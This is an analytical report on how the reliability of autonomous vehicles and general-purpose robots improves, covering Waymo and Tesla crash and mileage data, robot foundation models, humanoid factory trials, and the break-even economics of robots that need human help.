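In 2007 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its Urban Challenge on a closed air base in California. The cars had to cover about 60 miles (97 km) of mock city streets while obeying traffic rules and avoiding other vehicles. Six of the eleven finalists finished. Google hired several veterans of DARPA's races and in 2009 began its own project, which became Waymo in 2016.

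A blind man rode alone in one of Google's cars in Austin in 2015, and Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020. The Phoenix launch came 33 years after Dickmanns' drive. The roboticist Rodney Brooks cites this delay as a warning about how slowly robots come into use. For most of that time, self-driving cars covered very few miles. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Waymo took ten years to drive its first ten million autonomous miles and one year to drive the next ten million. A test driver was on board for most of those early miles.

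Waymo's driverless miles have grown much faster:

| Through | Total driverless miles |
|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 1 million |
| October 2023 | 7.1 million |
| September 2025 | 127 million |
| June 2026 | 271 million |

The total doubled about every five and a half months between October 2023 and September 2025, and took about eight months to double after that. Waymo (2023) reported more than 700,000 driverless rides with the public in one year. In November 2026 it was giving more than half a million a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*), enough to match the 2023 figure in about ten days.

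### What disengagements show

California requires companies that test self-driving cars with a driver on board to report every disengagement, which is any time the car leaves autonomous mode. This happens when the software hands control back to the driver or the driver takes over, so a disengagement is much like an intervention in a warehouse.

Google's first report covered 341 disengagements over 424,000 miles, or one every 1,240 miles. By November 2019, Google and Waymo had reported a total of 752 disengagements over 4.1 million miles, or one every 5,500 miles. As total mileage grew about tenfold, the average distance between disengagements rose with an exponent of about 0.65, slightly above NIST's usual range. In the final year alone, Waymo's cars averaged 13,200 miles between disengagements.

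The trend did not continue in 2021, when Waymo reported one disengagement every 8,000 miles, compared with one every 30,000 in 2020. The cars had probably not become four times worse, since Waymo was expanding its tests in San Francisco, where the streets are harder to drive. The figures therefore reflect changes in where the cars were tested as well as changes in how well they drove.

Other companies' records are also mixed. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) cites a study in which disengagements per mile fell as companies drove more, though the rates still missed the companies' own targets. It recommends fitting several reliability growth models and checking which predicts best, because no single model is consistently accurate. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) modeled vehicles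 individually, using the exact dates that California's reports have included since 2018. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that vehicle-level models showed reliability improving for some manufacturers. It also fits trends by company and month, but its data end in November 2019, before Waymo's driverless service opened to the public.

Disengagements are useless as a measure once a car has no driver to take over. They are still available for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), from the research organization METR, used them to compare progress in driving with progress in other kinds of AI. METR measures an AI system by the length of task it can complete half the time, where length is the time a person would take. For FSD, it counted an hour of driving without a disengagement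 as success at an hour-long task.

By this measure, FSD improved twofold about every 20 months. At that pace, a tenfold improvement takes about five and a half years. By comparison, AI systems' time horizons in software and reasoning were doubling every two to six months.

METR's data came from surveys and tracking apps used by Tesla owners, who may turn on FSD only where they expect it to work well. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead but could not find comparable data for it. The estimate is therefore rough and covers only one company's product as of 2025.

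METR's steady doubling and Duane's slowing growth can describe the same progress. If Duane's exponent is 0.4 and total experience doubles every eight months, reliability doubles every 20 months. Each additional mile improves reliability less, but the number of miles grows fast enough to make up for it. If the fleet stopped growing, each doubling would take longer than the last.

### Waymo's crash record

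Crashes are a better measure than disengagements for a driverless service. Through June 2026, Waymo had 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less common. Waymo reached these figures as follows:

1. It counted crashes that it had to report to the federal road safety agency. A crash counts if anyone involved was hurt, in any vehicle or on foot, regardless of who was at fault.
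2. For human drivers, it took police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways.
3. It gave more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense areas.
4. It raised the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police.

The fourth step helps Waymo, but without it Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo did not make this adjustment for crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and those were 82% less common.

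The comparison is with average drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so it does not show how Waymo compares with a careful person in a new car. It also doesn't adjust for time of day. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo's software keeps changing, so many of the miles are poor evidence of how the current version performs. Waymo replies that its recent miles make up most of the total.

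The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. Over about 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, a 68% reduction, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The institute's rate for Waymo is nearly twice Waymo's own rate for injury crashes, so it evidently counted a different set of crashes. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. But Waymo's own comparison shows its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90%, in San Francisco. The finding that Waymo crashes less often than people is therefore much more certain than the figure for any one city.

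The rule of three shows why the number of miles driven matters. In Los Angeles, Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in 67 million miles, so its true rate there is probably below 0.045 per million miles, compared with 0.15 for human drivers. In Atlanta it also had none, but in only 8.6 million miles, so its true rate could be as high as 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

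Waymo's injury figures can't show whether it has become safer with experience. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles through October 2023, 85% below the human rate at the time. The rate has since risen to 0.67, but the earlier figure is based on about three crashes, which are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.09 to 1.2.

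Airbag crashes are more informative. Waymo's cars had 34 in their first 71 million miles and about 45 in the next 200 million. The rate fell by about half, from 0.48 to 0.22 per million miles, while the human rate used for comparison barely changed. This gives an exponent of 0.37, well within the usual range for industry. With so few crashes, the exponent could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.5, and Waymo may have changed how it counts them in the meantime.

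If that exponent held, a further tenfold cut would take about 500 times Waymo's experience, or 136 billion miles. That is only about 4% of what Americans drive in a year. At the recent pace of one doubling every eight months, Waymo would reach that total in about six years, but it would need a fleet of roughly two million cars by then.

Waymo may not be able to get that far by improving its own driving. Nearly half of its injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and it has only 48% fewer of these than human drivers do. At intersections, by contrast, it had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 404. A car can avoid running a red light, but it can do less about a driver who hits it from behind.

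### Closed freeways

Waymo's crash comparison covers surface streets only, because its cars have driven relatively few freeway miles. Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in California in November 2025, after years of testing. In May 2026, it paused freeway rides nationwide after some of its cars entered freeway construction zones. It then recalled thousands of cars, some of which had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. It began gradually restoring freeway rides in late July.

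On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. In San Francisco, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then suspended all freeway rides, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

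Waymo later issued two recalls on the same day, one for closed freeway lanes and one for cars that failed to stay stopped when police signaled by hand. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). At the end of November, one of the two problems still had no fix.

None of the November incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not have appeared in Waymo's injury statistics even if those statistics covered freeways. A robotaxi service can have a low crash rate and still fail in ways that regulators will not accept, just as a warehouse robot can run without interventions and still drop things.

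The incidents also contradict the growth law's assumptions that repairs work and that failures are independent. Waymo had already tried to fix this fault, but the department found that cars kept entering construction zones afterward. A repair that works for the closures engineers have seen may not work for a different arrangement of cones and signs. Every car also runs much the same software, so three of them could make the same mistake at the same closure, which is rare among human drivers even though they make more mistakes overall.

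For a robotaxi company, one rare failure can outweigh millions of uneventful miles. In 2023 a car from Cruise, then Waymo's main American rival, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis the following year. Reimer thinks robotaxis can expand only if they are "magnitudes safer" than human drivers.

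### Was deep learning a jump?

Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, spread to self-driving cars soon after AlexNet's success in 2012. Dmitri Dolgov, then Waymo's chief technology officer, told Google's developer conference in 2018 that deep learning had cut errors in detecting pedestrians a hundredfold within months. At the pace of almost any earlier trend, that improvement would have taken more than ten years.

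The whole car improved much more gradually. Waymo's disengagements per mile fell tenfold from 2015 to 2019, and its public driverless service began a year later. A car that recognizes every pedestrian still has to predict where they will walk and choose a safe path, so those abilities became the bottleneck. Deep learning was a breakthrough in perception, but its benefits reached passengers in a series of steps. It may still have been necessary, since it is hard to see how Waymo could have reached today's crash rates with older methods of recognizing objects.

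A more recent candidate is the end-to-end model, a single neural network that turns camera images into driving commands. Older systems have separate modules for recognizing objects, predicting their movements and planning a path. Tesla moved FSD's city driving to an end-to-end model in early 2024. More than a year later, METR still described FSD's progress as slower than in the other fields it examined. METR's data are too noisy to rule out a modest jump in reliability. But a jump equal to ten years of progress at the rate METR measured would have made FSD about 64 times more reliable, and owners would surely have noticed.

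End-to-end models may have a larger effect on how quickly a company can enter new cities. According to Paxton's *Cybercab Scale-up* (2026), Tesla is betting on this, and there is some evidence in its favor. Tesla's driver-assistance software already works in many countries, and Wayve, a British company with a similar approach, once drove through 90 cities in 90 days. However, Wayve's tour was a demonstration, and a system that drives acceptably in 90 cities under supervision can still be far from reliable enough to carry passengers without supervision in one of them.

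### Tesla's driverless service

Tesla's robotaxis depend on cameras and need less detailed maps, while Waymo also uses laser sensors and maps each area in detail. Tesla started a trial in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, and began offering the public rides without one in January 2026.

Tesla's robotaxi fleet grew slowly at first. Elon Musk had planned for 500 cars by the end of 2025, but only about 20 were running unsupervised in June 2026, according to *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务* (刘, 2026), a report from China's National Business Daily. Tesla had 42 robotaxis registered in Texas at the time, and Waymo had 577. Musk said Tesla was waiting for a new version of FSD before expanding. The Austin fleet reported 17 crashes between July 2025 and April 2026, all with a human monitor on board. Two caused minor injuries.

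The service then expanded quickly. Its unsupervised total rose from 380,000 miles in late July to more than a million by September 3, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). On December 2 Tesla announced ten million autonomous miles, and a tracker that relies partly on reports from the public counted more than 1,300 vehicles. These include the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. It runs in Austin and Dallas and is due in Miami on December 10.

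If all ten million miles were unsupervised, Tesla went from one million to ten million in three months. Waymo took about nine months to go from one million to seven. But Kothari notes that Tesla did not say whether its total includes supervised driving. Tesla also had advantages unrelated to end-to-end learning. It builds its own cars, and most of its robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser than in many other states.

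Faster growth in miles does not show greater reliability, and Tesla has driven too few miles to match Waymo's evidence on serious crashes. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so by the rule of three, Tesla would need more than 14 million unsupervised miles without one to show that it does better. Less severe injuries are a more practical test for now. Average drivers in those cities would have about 38 injury crashes over ten million miles, enough for a meaningful comparison if Tesla reported its unsupervised miles and crashes separately.

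## General-purpose robot models and humanoids in the field

The networks in Amazon's warehouses and in self-driving cars each learned one job. Developers of robot foundation models want to do most of the training once and reuse it for many jobs. If that made new tasks much cheaper to add, these models could be the breakthrough that lets robots take on many kinds of work at about the same time. Several of the companies building them also make humanoids, because a model that can learn many jobs needs a body that can do them.

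### From web pictures to arm movements

In 2022 Google researchers showed that a language model could break a chore into steps. To clean up a spill, for instance, it would first have the robot find a rag. But the model could not move the robot's arm. According to Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Google solved this a year later by taking a language model that could also process images and training it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The new model, RT-2, turned a camera image and a written instruction into numbers for the gripper's position and rotation. Roboticists call this kind of model a vision-language-action model.

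Later models follow a similar recipe. The figures below describe one from the Toyota Research Institute (TRI) and come from the TRI LBM Team's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025):

1. Developers usually start with a network that has already learned from text and images on the web, so it can recognize a mug and connect it with the word.
2. They train it on robot recordings. Each one pairs what the robot's cameras and joint sensors registered with the movements a person made while steering it. TRI used about 1,700 hours of recordings, including more than 500 tasks of its own.
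3. To add a task, they collect demonstrations of it and train the model a little further, which is known as fine-tuning.
4. When the robot works, the model takes in the latest images, the position of the joints and an instruction. TRI's model starts from random numbers and corrects them in several passes until they describe a sensible movement. Many image generators use the same method, called diffusion. The output is a plan of 16 short time steps with 20 numbers for each.
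5. The robot carries out the first eight steps, and the model then makes a new plan from fresh images. At ten steps a second, it replans every 0.8 seconds.

Companies differ most in the first step. According to Epoch AI, 1X starts with a model that generates video, Skild AI with simulations of many robot bodies, and Generalist AI with recordings of physical interaction.

Large models tend to be more capable, but they are slow. The largest version of RT-2 needed four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second. Figure's *Helix* describes one solution, in which a slow network interprets the scene and the instruction while a fast one sends movement commands 200 times a second.

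### When a general model is worth its cost

Suppose a specialist model costs s to develop for each task. A general model costs F to pretrain and then f to adapt to each task. For K tasks, the costs are:

specialists = K × s

general model = F + K × f

The general model is cheaper once the number of tasks, K, exceeds F/(s − f), where F is the cost of pretraining, s is the cost of a specialist model for one task, and f is the cost of adapting the general model to one task. If pretraining costs $200 million, a specialist costs $1 million and each adaptation costs $200,000, the general model is cheaper after 250 tasks. Few companies have that many tasks to automate, but a developer that sells its model to 50 companies can spread the pretraining cost across them.

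The answer depends heavily on how much pretraining reduces the cost of a new task. Demonstrations might account for only $300,000 of the specialist's $1 million, with the rest spent on grippers, safety equipment and connections to the site's software. Using 80% fewer demonstrations would then save $240,000 per task, and the general model would become cheaper only after more than 800 tasks.

The formula assumes both kinds of model work equally well, but a cheaper model that drops more items may cost more in the end. It also treats F as a single payment, although developers keep training new generations of models.

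### How much data pretraining saves

TRI ran the most careful published test of whether f is lower than s. For each task, its researchers trained a specialist from scratch and fine-tuned their pretrained model, using the same demonstrations for both. The models ran in random order, and the people judging the robots did not know which one was running. The team ran 1,800 trials on real robots and, by Epoch AI's count, 47,000 in simulation.

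Pretraining made little difference on simple tasks already in the pretraining data when conditions were familiar. The fine-tuned model was clearly better on only three of 16 simulated tasks, but on ten when the researchers changed the conditions. Oddly, the simulated robot using this model didn't move at all in 89 of 200 runs when told to turn a cup upside down.

The saving in data was larger. On the real task of setting a breakfast table, which the specialist never finished, the pretrained model got further than the specialist even with only 15% of the demonstrations. Across five long simulated tasks, it needed less than 30% of the data to match a specialist. More pretraining helped most when demonstrations of the new task were scarce.

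The team aimed for success rates of around 50% by making the tasks hard, so these results show relative performance, not whether either model was ready for work. The pretrained model was not much use without fine-tuning. On real robots under familiar conditions, it did worse than the specialists, though an error in processing the pretraining data may have contributed. A new task still needed its own demonstrations, so f was lower than s but well above zero.

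### The Robot Olympics

Unlike TRI, which chose its own tasks, Physical Intelligence attempted the "Robot Olympics", a list of challenges that the roboticist Benjie Holson had published. They included washing a greasy pan, making a peanut butter sandwich and turning a sock inside out. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that most of the work was collecting demonstrations, and that most tasks needed less than nine hours of them.

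The robots completed the task in 52% of their attempts and got through 72% of the steps on average. The company also fine-tuned a vision-language model with no earlier training on robot data. It completed none of the tasks and only 9% of the steps, so knowledge from the web was not enough. Two of the hardest tasks were physically impossible for the robot regardless of how much data it was trained on, one of them because its gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve.

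Nine hours of demonstrations is little more than a day's work for one operator, but a robot that fails 48% of the time would need to halve its failure rate between five and six times to reach 1%. Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence developed a method in which a robot learns from its own attempts and from people's corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, it roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled throughput. At the rough rate suggested by the picking contests, halving failures would take about five years, though emptying warehouse bins is quite different from tasks such as making espresso, on which this method was tested.

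### Unfamiliar homes and scaling laws

Language models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power, a relationship researchers call a scaling law. Robot developers want one too, because it would let them estimate what a larger training run will achieve before they pay for it.

Figure announced a scaling law for robots in September 2026 along with its Helix 2.5 model, according to the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Figure pretrained the model on four amounts of data from Index, its dataset of human behavior, each twice the last. With every doubling, the model got better at predicting the robot's next movement. A curve fitted to the three smaller runs predicted the error of the largest to within 0.54% of the whole range.

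That law describes prediction error, but households care about whether the robot finishes its chores. The comparison gives only two success rates for chores, 9% without Index and 56% with it, which is too few to tell whether doubling the data again would raise success to 60% or 90%.

The 56% comes from 420 trials in 30 rented homes. A trial failed if the robot ran out of time or a person had to step in for safety.

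| Chore | What the robot had to finish | Successes in 140 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Pillows in place, duvet straight and covering the bed | 94 (67%) |
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and put in a basket | 87 (62%) |
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 56 (40%) |

The homes and objects were new to the robot, but Figure had fine-tuned a version of the model for each chore with demonstrations from other places.

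Tony Zhao, who runs the rival company Sunday Robotics, pointed to the 183 failures and argued that useful work takes reliability as well as generalization. Sunday's model folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. It is fairer to compare success rates per item. Figure's robot finished all four towels 62% of the time, which would mean about 89% per towel if each were equally likely to go wrong. By the same reasoning, it put away each toy about 94% of the time. Figure is therefore closer to Sunday than 56% suggests, but its robot still fails about twelve times as often per towel as Sunday's does per garment, and towels are simpler than most clothes.

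Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid systems, went further and said the results prove that imitating demonstrations does not generalize. By generalization he means working every time in every new place. That standard is reasonable for a product but too strict for judging whether learning transferred. The increase from 9% to 56% in unseen homes is hard to explain without transfer.

The comparison with Figure's previous model may matter more commercially. Helix 02 needed data from the place where it would work. Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's single-site success rate in 30 unseen homes with half as much task data, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). This removes the need to collect data at each site, which the formula above leaves out. Teaching a robot ten chores in 100 homes takes 1,000 rounds of data collection if every home needs new data, but only ten if what the robot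 learns carries over between homes.

Other developers are trying to eliminate fine-tuning. With in-context learning, a person shows the robot a task once, and the model uses the recording as a prompt, without retraining. *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* (Paxton, 2026) describes results from Generalist AI, Rhoda and Skild AI, and says that Skild's success rates follow a scaling law. An academic team led by Edward Johns taught a robot a thousand tasks in one day, with one demonstration of each. If learning from one demonstration worked reliably on a factory floor, f would fall to almost nothing. So far these are research results. The ability also doesn't seem to appear just because models get larger, so developers usually have to train for it.

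Google DeepMind has shown robots plugging power, USB and network cables into the front of a computer, and lacing a shoe about four times slower than a person. Epoch AI notes that the shoe demonstration did not include other shoes.

### Language models that steer robots directly

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model that turned out to be able to control robot arms. Earlier language models mostly gave high-level instructions, but Astra can specify the exact positions a gripper should move to. It briefly led RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of an older Physical Intelligence model. A Yale doctoral student told Williams that "currently it's not very useful" because it stops for seconds at a time to compute its next movement.

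Astra is much better at moving to the right place than at handling contact. It put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子* (母, 2026) reports that when Xu Huazhe, the founder of a Chinese robotics company, tested Astra, it could pick up a chopstick and hand it over, but could not push things with one, stack boxes or fold clothes.

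A newer version shows the same pattern in simulation. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave language models control of a simulated humanoid for ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, compared with 43 for the runner-up, and succeeded every time at playing a toy piano and fitting parts on a conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to its goal. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into a washing machine.

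These models change the economics because people who use them for writing and programming have already paid for the pretraining, so F is close to zero for a robot company. The main expense is running the model. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested Astra on a real two-armed robot. Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts at a task where conventional control software succeeded in 30%, but each attempt cost about $5, far more than a warehouse could pay to move one item.

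Roboticists disagree about whether language models will replace specialized robot models. Their slow speed, large size and reliance on unreliable internet connections count against it. Several Chinese founders expect language models to do the planning and smaller robot models to do the gripping. One of them, Zhu Zheng, thinks independent robot-model companies have only a year or two to prove themselves. Until recently, language models could not get a robot to grasp anything, so the dishwasher results may soon be out of date.

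### General models doing paid work

Two partners have used Physical Intelligence's models on their robots. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a robot from Weave Robotics handled laundry at a commercial cleaner and ran autonomously 92% of the time, with a person in control for the rest. At a warehouse, robots from Ultra Robotics used the same model to pack 165 items an hour.

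One partner writes on Physical Intelligence's website that every new generation of the model markedly improved success and throughput at its customers' sites. It adds that fewer problems also meant less fatigue for its "remote intervention team", so people were still helping from a distance.

These two deployments are probably the best evidence that general models can earn money. One model now does both laundry and order packing, which are quite different jobs. However, both deployments are small, and the 92% autonomy figure measures time, not how many garments were badly folded.

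Amazon may soon provide a larger test. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* lists a December 5, 2026, report that the company has built a robot model with 62 billion parameters and is running it on 500 robots. Amazon built separate software for stowing and picking, so one model that did both would be a significant change.

### Where humanoids work

Makers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to the research firm IDC, as reported in Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). The exact number is uncertain, and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists other counts, from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. By IDC's count, AgiBot shipped over 8,600. One estimate puts the combined share of AgiBot and Unitree, both Chinese companies, at about three quarters of the market.

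Most of these robots are probably not doing factory work. Another research firm, Counterpoint, counted more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter and attributed most of the growth to parks, shops and other public venues, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). A robot that greets visitors is a real deployment, but its sales are weak evidence of whether humanoids can handle parts. AgiBot has begun to measure its robots' productive work, according to The CODEW's *Autonomous & Robotics Watch* (2026). Those measurements would be more informative than shipments.

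The best-documented factory trial took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. Over ten months, Figure's humanoid picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding. Salvador reports that it moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, which averages about one part every 50 seconds and six hours of work per weekday. These totals don't show how often people had to help. To accommodate the robot, BMW also put up extra barriers and partitions and improved the plant's 5G coverage.

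The trial led to a larger deployment. Sacra, an investment research firm, says that 40 of Figure's newer humanoids now work at the plant, and that problems with the forearm and wrist electronics influenced the newer design. Amazon's robot arms improved through the same incremental process.

Agility Robotics' Digit has been moving plastic totes at a GXO warehouse in Georgia since 2024, under a paid contract. Totes are rigid and similar in shape, so the job avoids most of the difficulty of handling loose goods. Robotics & Automation News reports that if GXO's trials of Apptronik's humanoids succeed, GXO would pay for them as a service ("robotics-as-a-service") instead of buying them.

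CATL's humanoids probably have the hardest manipulation job of any humanoids in production use, because the cables they plug into battery packs twist and sag. The company reports 99% reliability. At that rate, if a pack had ten of these cables, people would have to correct about one pack in ten.

Two other prominent makers have said more about building humanoids than about using them. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Tesla has started producing its Optimus robot in Fremont and that Elon Musk said customers could receive some in 2027. The Chinese maker UBTech opened a factory in Liuzhou in September 2026 that can build more than 10,000 robots a year, according to *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (Le Fil Robotique, 2026). Some of those robots will roll on wheels instead of walking.

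In homes, remote control is part of the product. 1X sells its NEO humanoid for $20,000 with what it calls basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote expert to supervise chores the robot does not know. The sessions could also provide training data, but they let a stranger see into the owner's home.

### Brooks's case against humanoid dexterity

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks much of the money going into humanoids is wasted. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he argues that current humanoids will not become dexterous however much companies spend on training them. His reason is that developers train them largely on videos and on demonstrations by remote operators, which record little about touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch alone (Fortune, 2025), and people use them constantly, for example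 to feel that a glass is slipping before they can see it move. If dexterity depends on this kind of information, collecting more of the same data won't supply it.

Brooks also warns that walking humanoids are dangerous to be near because they can fall. A 70 kg robot whose center of mass drops by 80 cm releases about 550 joules, as much as a 7 kg bowling ball falling from eight meters. He advises people to stay at least three meters away from a full-size walking robot, according to Scientific American. He predicted that it would take more than ten years for humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be used profitably. Earlier that year, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called useful humanoids "a few-years-away problem".

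Developers have answered the point about touch in two ways, one of which is to add touch sensors to robots. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a robot with touch sensors in its fingertips and cameras in its palms, both of which feed the model directly. But these sensors are far fewer than the 17,000 touch receptors in a human hand, and they can only record what robots do, so they add no touch data to recordings of people.

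The other answer is that robots may need less touch than Brooks thinks. Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key without any force sensing, which surprised the man who set the challenge. Sunday's 99.1% on garments and CATL's 99% on flexible cables are also hard to reconcile with the claim that today's approach can't produce dexterity. But these results come from companies with products to sell, and each covers one narrow skill, so they don't refute Brooks's broader claim about hands that can do nearly anything. Astra fitted a puzzle piece in two of 20 attempts, as one would expect if contact is the hard part, although a model that pauses for seconds would struggle with such a task even with a sense of touch.

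The strongest form of Brooks's prediction looks less likely than it did in 2025. His ten-year forecast could already be wrong if CATL's robots cost less than the workers they replace, which CATL would have to show with its own accounts. The safety argument has held up better. BMW added barriers around its humanoid. The main reason for the human shape is to fit into places where people work, so a humanoid that has to work behind barriers loses some of its advantage over an ordinary robot arm.

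### Has a new task become cheaper to add?

In the laboratory, general-purpose robot models have reduced the need for new training data. Toyota Research Institute's model needed less than a third of the usual demonstrations, Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of data for most of its tasks, and Figure no longer needed data from each home.

It is much less clear whether robots at customers' sites can take on a second job for less than the first one cost. The humanoids at BMW, GXO and CATL each do one job, and none of these deployments has shown such a saving. Physical Intelligence's model does two jobs, but on two companies' robots and with people on call. Epoch AI found that most autonomous robots in routine commercial use still do simple tasks that purpose-built systems already do well.

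Data is also only part of the cost. BMW's barriers and network upgrades would have cost the same if Figure's model had learned the job from a single demonstration. A better model would not have made Physical Intelligence's gripper narrow enough for the sleeve. As demonstrations get cheaper, site and hardware costs like these make up a larger share of f, and better models do little to reduce them.

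General models therefore do not yet pass the test of moving several unrelated tasks into production within a year or two with little extra work on each, though they come closer than anything else in robotics. Physical Intelligence's partner reports that performance rose at working sites when a new model arrived, which is the kind of evidence the breakthrough view needs. But the reports describe a series of improvements, and a remote team was still in place after the latest one.

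## Cost, human backup and the point at which a robot pays

Even the best general-purpose robot models still need people on call, and someone has to pay those people. Whether a robot is worth buying therefore depends on how often it needs help as well as on the price of the machine. For a repeated task, a simple formula combines the two:

cost per task = (robot's cost per hour ÷ throughput) + (share of tasks needing a person × cost of each intervention)

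Suppose a warehouse worker costs $25 an hour and stows 243 items an hour, the rate of people who worked beside Amazon's Stow robots. Each item then costs 10.3 cents to stow. With a robot that costs $10 an hour and works at Stow's rate of 224 items an hour, each item costs 4.5 cents, but every intervention that takes a worker two minutes adds 83 cents. The hourly costs and the intervention time are assumptions.

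| Share of items needing help | Robot's cost per item | Worker's cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.1 cents | 10.3 cents |
| 10% | 12.8 cents | 10.3 cents |
| 7% | 10.3 cents | 10.3 cents |
| 5% | 8.6 cents | 10.3 cents |
| 1% | 5.3 cents | 10.3 cents |

The robot costs the same as a worker when it needs help with 7% of items. Suppose that share starts at 20% and falls by 14% a year, the rough rate suggested by the picking contests. After six years the robot needs help with 8.1% of items and still costs more than a worker. A year later it costs very slightly less. A manager who looked only at cost would therefore buy no robots for six years and then order enough for the whole building.

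Making interventions shorter helps as much as making them rarer. If each took one minute, the robot would break even when it needed help with 14% of its items. A remote helper who solved the problem on a screen in 15 seconds would cost about 10 cents a time, and the robot would pay even if it needed help with half its items. However, a remote helper can't pick a dropped item off the floor.

### When sites differ

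Sites reach the break-even point at different times because they pay different wages and handle different goods. A robot saves more money where wages are higher, but each intervention is also more expensive there. A worker could stow about eight items in the two minutes an intervention takes, so a robot that needs help with more than one item in eight never pays for itself, however high the wage.

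The next table shows how many years pass before the robot becomes cheaper, with the other assumptions unchanged. Compared with an average site, half as many items need help at sites with easy goods, and twice as many at sites with hard goods.

| Worker's cost per hour | Easy goods | Average goods | Hard goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 3.8 years | 8.4 years | 13.0 years |
| $25 | 2.4 years | 7.0 years | 11.6 years |
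| $30 | 1.6 years | 6.2 years | 10.8 years |

With the same steady improvement, the rollout now takes more than a decade. The type of goods affects the date when a robot pays much more than the wage does. Raising the worker's cost from $20 to $30 brings that date forward by about two years, while switching from hard goods to easy ones brings it forward by nine. Real sites differ by smaller steps than these, so adoption would follow a smoother curve.

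A breakthrough would produce a different pattern. If a new model immediately cut interventions to a quarter of their starting level, robots would become cheaper at every site with easy or average goods at the same time, and only later at sites with hard goods.

A large company with very similar sites could also switch to robots suddenly without any technical breakthrough. Amazon uses the same kind of pod in many warehouses, so a jump in its robot orders might only mean that the robots had become worth their cost. A jump across many companies with different wages and goods would be better evidence of a technical advance.

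### The people behind the robots

In warehouses, the helpers mostly handle exceptions, the cases a robot can't deal with. Nieves (2026), who runs the robotics company Plus One Robotics, gives examples in *It's Time for the Robotics Industry to "Prove it"*, such as a dented carton, a misaligned label, or a multipack that the gripper treats as a single item. He writes that one person handling exceptions for a fleet can be responsible for several times the throughput of a manual operation, but he doesn't say how many robots that person looks after.

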